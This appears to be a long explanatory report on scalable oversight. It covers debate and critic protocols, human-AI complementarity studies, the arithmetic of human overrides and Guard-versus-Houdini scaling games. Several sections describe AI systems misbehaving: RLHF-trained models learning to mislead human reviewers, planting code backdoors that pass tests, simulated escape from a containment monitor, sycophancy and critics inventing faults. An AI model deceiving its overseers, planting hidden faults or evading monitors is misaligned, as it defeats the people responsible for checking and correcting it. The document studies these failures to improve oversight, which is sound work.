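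The two parts of the condition always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, roughly what the judge would have scored by copying the critic's verdicts. The critic's advantage alone could therefore account for most of the gain. Checking would matter more if the critic were dishonest, which this experiment didn't test. The similar scores also suggest that a judge who depends on a critic will seldom do much better than the critic.

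Rebuttals didn't help the judge. In each successful pairing, the judge scored about the same after seeing only the answer and the critic's opening position as after a full debate, and gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. Adding a second consultant didn't help either. It made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair and lowered the judge's score with the smaller one.

Five pairings are a small basis for a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues stress that their condition is a hypothesis, "not a law established at scale". They also can't fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in capability, partly because the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems. They tested only verdicts, so rebuttals may still be useful in training.

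Their work also shows how much such a test depends on a good answer key. In an earlier experiment with BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, debate appeared to make judges accept 90% of wrong answers, up from 30% when they saw the answer alone. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review later flagged 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks.

### A stronger judge needs less help

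The team also judged the larger Qwen pair's transcripts again with a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. They also tried simpler instructions than the original ones, which had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own answer and to work through an example independently.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Debate's gain |
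|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9, not significant |

With simpler instructions, debate's score barely changed, but its advantage shrank because the judge's score without a critic rose. Half of the smaller judge's original gain came from instructions that made it too likely to reject correct answers, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. Simpler instructions don't always help, since they lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores.

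A weaker judge lost 11 points in consultancy under the original instructions but almost nothing in debate. With a good critic, reliability may therefore depend much less on the judge's own skill, at least over part of the range of capability gaps.

The benefit of debate can't be independent of the judge's skill over the whole range. Neither Gemma 7B nor Qwen3-4B gained anything from debate in any of the text experiments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an alternative for such judges, in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did worse than debate for two stronger ones, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of consultants. The method can also miss errors that both consultants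 make, because they will agree without exposing them.

### People judging a recent model

People may respond to debate differently from small AI models. In their October 2026 paper, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about 10 little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Across all the experiments, none of which used text hidden from the judges, 507 people gave verdicts. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a single debate or took part in a consultancy, and then chose again.

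| Human accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Part of the improvement could have come without any insight, because people who start below 50% on a two-way choice would rise to 50% if the debate merely confused them into guessing. The consultancy group didn't start below 50%, so it couldn't improve this way. The final 57.6% is only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

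The best human result came from a weighted vote among several judges, who improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges to a panel didn't help significantly. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

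### Critics and invented faults

If a single critique provides most of the benefit of a debate, a developer might train a model just to write critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to critique summaries of short texts. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique pointed out that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. People who could read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that another person had written to mislead.

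The study also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, much as Zhou and colleagues later found that stronger models' errors were harder to detect. But larger models were also better critics, and on most tasks they were better at finding flaws in their own work. If this continued, overseers would be able to check stronger models with the help of equally strong critics. The evidence comes from 2022 models that were doing fairly simple tasks and had no incentive to hide anything. Even then, the models seemed to recognise some flaws that they didn't put into words, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

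In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to critique code. Evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for naturally occurring errors, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. They sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

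Counting the flaws a critic finds measures only how well it helps the judge catch wrong answers. An invented flaw can make the judge reject a right answer, and such rejections make up a larger share of the judge's errors as the overseen system improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the system is right half the time, four out of five objections are justified. If the system is right 90% of the time, the critic objects to 8 wrong answers and 18 right ones in every 100 answers, so fewer than a third of its objections are justified. A judge who defers to the critic will then reject more right answers than wrong ones.

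### Choosing a protocol for a given gap

What the judge lacks matters more than the size of the gap on a general scale.

| The judge's situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| She hasn't read a source but could | Give her the source |
| The source is too long for her to read | Debate, with quotations that software verifies |
| She tells right answers from wrong about as well as the best available critic | Let her judge alone |
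| The critic is clearly better at this, and she can test specific objections | One critique, without rebuttals |
| She can't test the critic's objections | A more capable judge, or an easier task |

To find the right row, the developer needs to run a trial on tasks with known answers. The developer should first have the judge and the critic assess the same answers separately, and compare their acceptance and detection rates. If the critic isn't better, debate will probably add little. If it is, the judge should see the critiques and give her verdicts again. The developer should also slip in some false objections to right answers and some endorsements of wrong ones. A judge who accepts most of these isn't checking them, and her good results on the other answers will last only as long as the critic is honest and right.

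In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the model that wrote the answer, and most of its mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers. A critic from another developer might share fewer of the answering model's blind spots. It could then be more useful even if it were somewhat less accurate, provided it still outperformed the judge on the answers that the answering model gets wrong.

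## Human overseers of systems that outperform them

A person can help oversee a system that is right more often than she is if she is right about some of the things it gets wrong. In the safety-relevant tests run by Shi and colleagues, committees of three people were slightly less accurate than the main comparison model, Claude Sonnet, but they were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. It is hard to tell which items those are, because the committees were also wrong on many items that Sonnet got right.

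### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues define the *opportunity* as the share of items that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong, and the *risk* as the share that the AI gets right and the human gets wrong. Their results for unaided committees and Sonnet imply the following split of the 3,957 items.

| Share of items (%) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8 | 12.7 (opportunity) |
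| Humans wrong | 15.5 (risk) | 22.0 |

Someone who always knew whose answer to take would be right on 78.0% of the items, 12.7 points more than the AI alone and 15.5 points more than the humans alone. No method of choosing between the two answers can therefore beat the better party by more than the smaller of the opportunity (the share of items only the humans get right) and the risk (the share only the AI gets right). When the AI is the better party, as it is here, the limit is the opportunity.

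The opportunity can't exceed the AI's error rate, so a person can add at most 2 percentage points to the accuracy of a system that is wrong on 2% of items. The 12.7% is probably higher than it would be in most real work, because the team only used tasks on which the models they screened scored below 70%.

A second AI model could also correct the first, but it would miss more of the first model's errors than the human committee would. On the held-out test items, a perfect choice between the answers of Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for a perfect choice between either model's answer and the committee's.

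### The arithmetic of overriding

In practice a reviewer has no perfect way of choosing. She reads the AI's answer and overrides it when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose she flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Each question has two possible answers, so every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of questions, her overrides change its accuracy by

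0.6*e* − 0.2(1 − *e*).

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 140 | +4.0 |
| 25% | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 180 | −12.0 |
| 2% | 12 | 196 | −18.4 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but her false alarms matter more as the system improves. A reviewer who flags a share *d* of wrong answers and *f* of right ones breaks even when the system's error rate is *f* / (*d* + *f*). To break even with a system that is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer in the table would have to cut her false alarms from 20% of right answers to about 1.2%, while still catching 60% of the errors.

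The table may even overstate how well she does. AI verifiers catch a smaller share of errors as the answering model improves, and the same may be true of people. On questions with more than two possible answers, she also has to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

She can still be useful if a flag triggers a second check instead of a reversal. With the 2% system, she would flag 208 answers in every 1,000, of which 12 would be real errors. An accurate second check would reduce the errors from 20 to 8, but the checker would have to review about 17 answers for each error found.

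Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, which is often wrong for safety. If each flag blocks an action the AI has proposed, blocking 12 harmful actions along with 196 harmless ones is worthwhile when a harmful action is more than about 16 times as bad as a needless block. A reviewer who greatly lowers a system's accuracy might therefore still be worth employing where harmful actions are that serious, such as at a power station.

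### A success in fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a task on which people and a more accurate AI together did better than either alone, a result called *complementarity*. Online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI rater judged the same sentences by searching the web for evidence, producing 50 verdicts on each. The team used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and measured its confidence as the share of usable verdicts that agreed with that answer.

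The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of raters on 80.6%. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the combination reached 89.3% overall. They chose one of the cutoffs that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

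They then tested whether the AI could help the raters with the sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups of raters saw different parts of its work, or none. Average accuracy rose significantly only when raters saw the AI's search results with the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| Rater accuracy (%) | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 |
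| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86 | Significantly lower than with no help |

The last row shows *over-reliance*, which means accepting the AI's conclusion even when people would have done better alone. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but they lost so much accuracy when it was wrong that they had no significant gain overall. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts avoided the over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate.

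When raters with the search results and quotations handled the low-confidence sentences, the combination reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Help that works for new raters may therefore need retesting once they have more experience.

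### A larger AI lead and a smaller gain

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers. The 1,886 items covered specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and the detection of deception. On the 952 items used to test the combined methods, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

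The opportunity, meaning the share of items where the raters were right and the AI was wrong, was 8.9%. Together with the 19-point gap, this implies that the risk, the share where the AI was right and the raters were wrong, was about 28%. So when the two disagreed and one was right, it was the AI about three times out of four. The team tried several rules for choosing between the two answers based on the confidence of the AI and the raters. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four items. The team calculated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result can't be distinguished from no gain at all.

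The rules used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of the items, because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed correcting. On the three deception datasets, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Human and AI errors differed most on two of these datasets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an overseer can spot sabotage by an AI agent, people noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations. A rule based on confidence couldn't make use of this difference.

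Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on a subset of items where the AI was least confident. One was showing raters the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose 17.4 points on items the AI got right, but the 5.3-point rise on items it got wrong was not statistically significant. The researchers interpreted this as over-reliance on the AI. It could also mean that the help was harmless but not very useful on the items the AI got wrong.

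In the other kind of help, the AI divided each question into parts and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. This did not improve results on the deception items. When the conversation was about gardening, the AI asked people to check the gardening advice and never asked whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who relies on an AI to divide up her work may never be shown the most important question.

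### When help hides the AI's errors

The October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues tested similar forms of help on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 35,613 judgements. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, with Sonnet's confidence hidden, to discourage raters from just taking its top answer. Another group worked through subtasks prepared by Gemini, which filled in the answers where its confidence was high.

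| Committee accuracy (%) | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidate answers, all items | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Sonnet's candidate answers, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini's subtasks, all items | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemini's subtasks, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2 | 21.8 |

Overall accuracy changed little with help, but the opportunity was much smaller, falling from 12.7% to about 7% for Sonnet. People with help gave more right answers where the AI was already right, answers the AI could have supplied alone. On one set of detailed plans for unsafe actions, committees correctly judged 89.7% of the plans unaided, 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks and 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates.

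How raters used the help suggests why. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters seldom chose the right one. On a test of detecting lies by AI models, they chose it in only 11% of the cases where they picked a listed answer. Gemini's subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge it filled in 96% of them itself, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own.

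These comparisons are observational, as Shi and colleagues stress, so they don't establish that the help caused the drop. The study also identified AI errors from the models' standalone answers, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two datasets the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. Because the AI and human committees were nearly equal overall, the study doesn't show how much people would correct an AI that far outperformed them.

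Rules for choosing between the human and AI answers didn't achieve the possible gain from combining them either. The team tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the chosen answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The size of the AI's lead doesn't explain the different outcomes of these studies. The lead was about 7 points over the human majority in fact-checking, 19 points in the study by Xu and colleagues and 3 points here. The gain was 1.6 points in fact-checking and close to zero in the other two. Fact-checking differed in that the AI's confidence identified items on which people were more accurate than the AI. The AI's accuracy fell much further than theirs on those items.

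### Results from many experiments

Researchers outside AI safety have studied the same problem for years, often with AI systems that advise doctors, customers or managers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared each human-AI combination with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

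| Which did better alone | Combination compared with the better party (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |
| All experiments | −0.23 |

When the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person made the result worse by about half a standard deviation on average. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an earlier study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same set-up for several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%.

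People in the hotel task did much better with the AI than without it, and the same pattern held across the experiments (*g* = +0.64 compared with people alone). A company that measures only whether AI helps its staff could report a large improvement while getting worse results than the AI alone would have produced.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, so the exact values are less certain than the general pattern, which matches the earlier review.

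The typical experiment may also have given people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included conditions that showed participants the correct answer after each case. When people received the AI's explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them might explain the contrast. Still, it is plausible that people need to see an AI's explanations fail before they learn when to distrust them.

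### Training on human approval

The override arithmetic kept the reviewer's skill fixed, but training can also change how hard a system's errors are for her to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and to write programs. The training rewarded the models for answers that people would approve.

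For the stories, the reward came from models trained on human judgements, either of arguments about these stories or of chatbot replies in general. For the programs, the team rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate a reviewer who runs a few simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

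| | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgements of story arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The trained model's answers were hardly more correct than before training. Reviewers used the full three minutes on story questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote. Its wrong answers about stories had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

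Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found the experiment's main weakness in its code when they tried to build on the work. As they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward models for the story questions never saw the stories. The model in training saw only the beginning of each story, which didn't contain enough information to answer roughly 87% of the questions. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding right. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

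Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training that used general chat preferences, this time using a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. They didn't rerun the other two training set-ups or repeat the tests with people. When they withheld the full stories again but kept their other changes, including the newer model and prompting it to reason step by step, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, but they didn't test which of the other changes made the difference. The original team replied that they had deliberately limited the information because real reviewers often can't check everything either.

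The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people, but better evidence of what a system may learn when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That is a real danger when the overseen system is far more capable than its overseer. The comparison with such a system is still incomplete, because it might be able to work out the right answer and defend it more easily than a wrong one, whereas these models usually had no way of finding the right answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

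Approval can distort answers in other ways too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when people's preferences teach a model to agree with its users more. A reviewer who shares a user's mistaken belief would be unlikely to object when the model agrees with it.

### Designing a review process

A review process should collect the reviewer's own judgement before showing her the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues propose testing this, and earlier research on decision-making found that committing to an answer first can reduce over-reliance. If she needs help, the fact-checking results support giving her sources and quotations without a conclusion. Even when she is reviewing the AI's answer itself, she can work on the question before reading it. Keeping her first answer on record also lets the developer measure opportunity and risk on items with known answers, and see whether showing her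 the AI's view makes her corrections better or worse.

The next decision is which answers to send to the reviewer from the override example. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 200 are wrong. If she checked them all and reversed every answer she flagged, she would correct 120 errors and create 1,960 new ones. Now suppose a warning signal picks out 400 answers, of which 120 are wrong. The error rate among these is 30%, above her break-even point of 25%. If she checked only these, she would correct 72 errors and create 56 new ones.

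| What happens to flagged answers | Errors left in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| Reviewer reverses all 128 flagged answers | 184 |
| Experts check the 128 flagged answers and correct the errors | 128 |

The signal turns a harmful reviewer into a slightly useful one, and the expert check makes her considerably more useful. This assumes she does as well on the selected answers as on others, which may be optimistic because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people. The answers that nobody reviews also still contain 80 errors.

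The signal could be the AI's stated confidence, disagreement between its repeated answers, or disagreement with another model. The developer has to check that the signal predicts errors for each type of task, since confidence worked for fact-checking but was useless for detecting deception. Reviewers should also see a random sample of the answers that the signal treats as safe, because a system can be confidently wrong.

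Finally, the developer should slip some answers known to be wrong and some known to be right into the reviewer's ordinary work, to measure how often she catches errors and how often she flags correct answers. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time, someone would have to grade about 5,000 ordinary answers to find 100 errors, whereas the developer can insert 100 known errors over a few weeks. These should come from the current system's real mistakes where possible, because crude errors are easier to catch and will inflate her detection rate. Nobody should act on the planted answers, and the developer should exclude them when estimating how often the system fails.

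Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed might also help them learn when to distrust the system, as the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests. The developer should use new errors in each round of measurement, so that reviewers can't score well just by remembering old ones. As with AI overseers, the developer should run another round for each new system, and should also do so for each new form of help.

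## Fitting a curve of oversight success against the gap

A success rate measured for one overseer and one overseen system applies only to that pair. To estimate the rate for an untested pair, such as one that includes a new model, we need to know how success changes with the capability of each side. In a scaling-law paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, Engels and colleagues fitted curves to this relationship in four games between a Guard (the overseer) and a Houdini (the system trying to defeat oversight). The same method would work for any contest with a clear winner.

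### From games to ratings

The experimenters had each of 15 language models play Guard against all 15 as Houdini. For each game, this gave a table of 225 win rates, with a row for each Guard and a column for each Houdini. They then fitted two domain Elo ratings for each model, one per role, to this table.

An invented table with two Guards and two Houdinis shows how this works.

| Guard's win rate | Houdini X | Houdini Y |
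|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 64% | 36% |
| Guard B | 50% | 24% |

A win rate of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and 36% to a deficit of 100. If X has a rating of 1000, A must have 1100 and Y must have 1200. B and X are evenly matched, so B also has 1000, and the formula then predicts that B will beat Y 24% of the time, which matches the table. If B had beaten Y in 40% of their games, no four ratings could have matched the table exactly. Large mismatches of this kind are a sign that some Guards do unusually well or badly against particular Houdinis.

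The method also needs games that each side sometimes loses. A Guard that wins every time has no finite rating, because the formula's win probability approaches 100% without reaching it.

### From ratings to a curve

The next step is to plot each model's domain rating against its general rating, for which Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena scores. They expected the points to follow a line that is flat, then rises, then is flat again:

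- E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

Here g is a model's general rating and E(g) is its predicted domain rating. The slope is α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁). The paper calls the curve a "Double ReLU" because it is the difference between two copies of the ReLU, a function common in neural networks that is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line.

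Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above g₂, more capability no longer improves play. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise. Between these points, the slope measures how well general capability converts into skill at the game. With a slope of 0.5, gaining 100 general points adds 50 domain points and multiplies a player's odds of winning by 1.33. With a slope of 2, it adds 200 domain points and multiplies the odds by 3.16. The paper acknowledges that the straight middle section is a simplification, since real gains may speed up or slow down.

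The height of each line, or its intercept, also matters. If the Guard's line lies above the Houdini's, a model playing against a copy of itself will usually win as Guard.

The full curve has four adjustable parameters, and 15 models may not be enough to pin them all down. Removing one or both plateaus gives a simpler curve. More parameters never make the best fit worse, so choosing whichever curve lies closest to the points would always favor the most complicated one. The experimenters instead used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges a price for each parameter:

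AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

In this formula, k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the observed data under the curve with its best-fitting parameters. The curve with the lowest AIC is the best of the candidates, though all of them may still fit poorly. With 15 models, and if the points are normally distributed around the curve, the full curve has a lower AIC than a straight line only if it reduces the total squared error by at least 23%. A common correction for small samples raises that threshold to about 43%.

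### A check on a solved game

To see whether real models follow the three-part curve, Engels and colleagues first used a game called Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting upward, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says "21" wins. Each language model read the rules and wrote a program to play the game, and the programs then played one another.

The game has a simple winning strategy. A player who stops at 16 will win, because the opponent can only stop at 17, 18, 19 or 20, and 21 is within reach from all of them. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. The first player can therefore say "1" and then, on each later turn, say enough numbers that the opponent's last turn and her own add up to five numbers. A program that does this can't lose when it goes first, so a more capable model can't do better.

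The ratings showed all three parts of the curve: a flat stretch among the weakest models, a rise, and another flat stretch once models had discovered the winning strategy. Some of the weaker models departed from this pattern. Among the strongest models, ratings were consistently higher in one role than in the other, as expected in a game that favors the first player.

This is a reasonable check that the curve can occur, but it is weaker evidence about oversight. Anyone who knows the strategy could have predicted the upper plateau. In the four oversight games, nobody knows what perfect play looks like or how capable a model would need to be to achieve it.

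### Four oversight games

In the party game *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) play against one Mafia member (the Houdini) whose identity they don't know. Each night the Mafia member removes a player, and each day everyone talks and then votes to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by voting out the Mafia member, who wins once only one villager is left. Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with general capability, but more steeply for the Guards, so general capability helped more with detecting deception than with practising it.

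The villagers lose after only two wrong votes. If each vote removed a player at random, they would still win 38% of games that began by day and 47% of games that began by night. This seems to conflict with Engels and colleagues' statement that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate. A Guard that wins half its Mafia games may have shown very little skill, and results for other numbers of villagers and Mafia members could be quite different.

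In *Debate*, the two debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard, who wins by choosing the right answer. The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges improved with general capability, while the debaters' ratings stayed level, which the experimenters expected because the debaters work against each other. The slopes were similar on the QuALITY stories and on a set of logic puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ratings for both roles mostly stayed level as capability rose. The slope evidently depends on both the game and the set of questions.

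In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini plants a hidden fault in a program. The altered program must pass its original tests, which the Houdini can't see, but fail on an input that the Houdini names. The Guard then inspects the code. This was the only game in which the Houdini's line was steeper than the Guard's. The Guard's line started higher but rose only slightly. Even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. If the lines continued, a future model could be better at this game as a Houdini than as a Guard.

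In *Wargames*, two models simulate, in writing, a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. The Houdini plays the company's AI and tries to escape, and the Guard plays the monitor that tries to contain it. In each of five simulated months, both sides send a list of five actions to a narrator, always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which writes up what happened and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times. The Guards' ratings rose with general capability, while the Houdinis' hardly changed. The paper describes the Houdini line as mostly constant, but in a forum post Engels and colleagues describe it as rising more slowly than the Guards' line. They also say the Guards' points fit their line much better than the Houdinis' points fit theirs.

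| Game | Slope for Guards | Slope for Houdinis | Side that benefits if both improve equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Steep | Rising, but less steep | Guard |
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | Rising | About zero | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Steep | Houdini |
| Wargames | Rising | About zero | Guard |

Engels and colleagues conclude that the best oversight arrangements would give Guards a high starting point and a steep slope, and give Houdinis a shallow slope. Of the four arrangements, debate comes closest, at least on the questions where judges improved.

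### What the Backdoor Code slope measures

The line for Houdinis in Backdoor Code seems to be steep because more capable models are better at producing working faults, not because they are better at hiding them. The experimenters tested the two steps separately. More capable models produced working faults for more of the programs, but among working faults shown to a single fixed Guard (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), those from more capable models were no more likely to escape detection.

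A Houdini can therefore raise its rating substantially in this game without becoming any stealthier. Suppose the Guard catches 60% of working faults, whoever wrote them. If a weak Houdini produces a working fault in 20% of games, it wins 8% of them and the Guard wins 92%. If a stronger Houdini does so in 80% of games, the Guard's win rate falls to 68%. The stronger Houdini's rating is 293 points higher, although the Guard catches the same share of working faults from both.

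In this example the Guard's win rate can never drop below 60%, because a Houdini can't produce working faults more than 100% of the time. The Houdini's line would have to level off, so extending its straight section would give too pessimistic a forecast. But it would be too optimistic to assume that stealth will never improve. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and Engels and colleagues say the planted faults were often obvious to people, since they only had to pass automated tests. Zhou and colleagues found that honest mistakes become harder to detect as the answering model improves, so deliberate ones probably will too eventually.

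Anyone running a similar test should report how often the attack works separately from how often the overseer catches one that works.

### Why the gap alone does not fix the odds

The fitted lines make it possible to calculate the odds for any pair of models. Suppose both are on the rising part of their curves. The Guard has general rating g and domain rating b_G + m_G·g, where m_G is the slope of the Guards' line and b_G sets its height. The Houdini's general rating is higher by the gap Δ, and its line has slope m_H and height b_H. The Houdini's lead in domain points is then

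(b_H − b_G) + m_H·Δ + (m_H − m_G)·g.

The middle term is the effect of the gap. The last term depends on the Guard's capability and disappears only if the two slopes are equal. When they differ, oversight across the same gap can be easy at one level of Guard capability and hard at another.

In two invented games, the Houdini's general rating is always 200 points above the Guard's. In the first, which resembles Backdoor Code, a model with a general rating of 1100 has a domain rating of 1200 as Guard and 800 as Houdini. Each further general point adds 0.2 domain points for Guards and 1.2 for Houdinis. A Houdini with a general rating of 1300 has a domain rating of 800 + 1.2 × 200 = 1040. This is 160 points below the domain rating of a Guard at 1100, so the Guard wins 72% of the time. In the second game, which is more like Mafia, the slopes are swapped, and the model with a general rating of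 1100 has a domain rating of 900 as Guard and 1020 as Houdini.

| General ratings of Guard and Houdini | Guard's win probability, Houdinis gain more | Guard's win probability, Guards gain more |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 and 1300 | 72% | 28% |
| 1300 and 1500 | 44% | 56% |
| 1500 and 1700 | 20% | 80% |

The gap is 200 points in every row, but the Guard's chances range from 20% to 80%. A developer who found oversight fairly reliable at this gap with small models in the first game would be badly wrong to expect the same with larger ones. In the second game, poor results with small models would lead the developer to abandon an oversight method that would soon work with larger ones.

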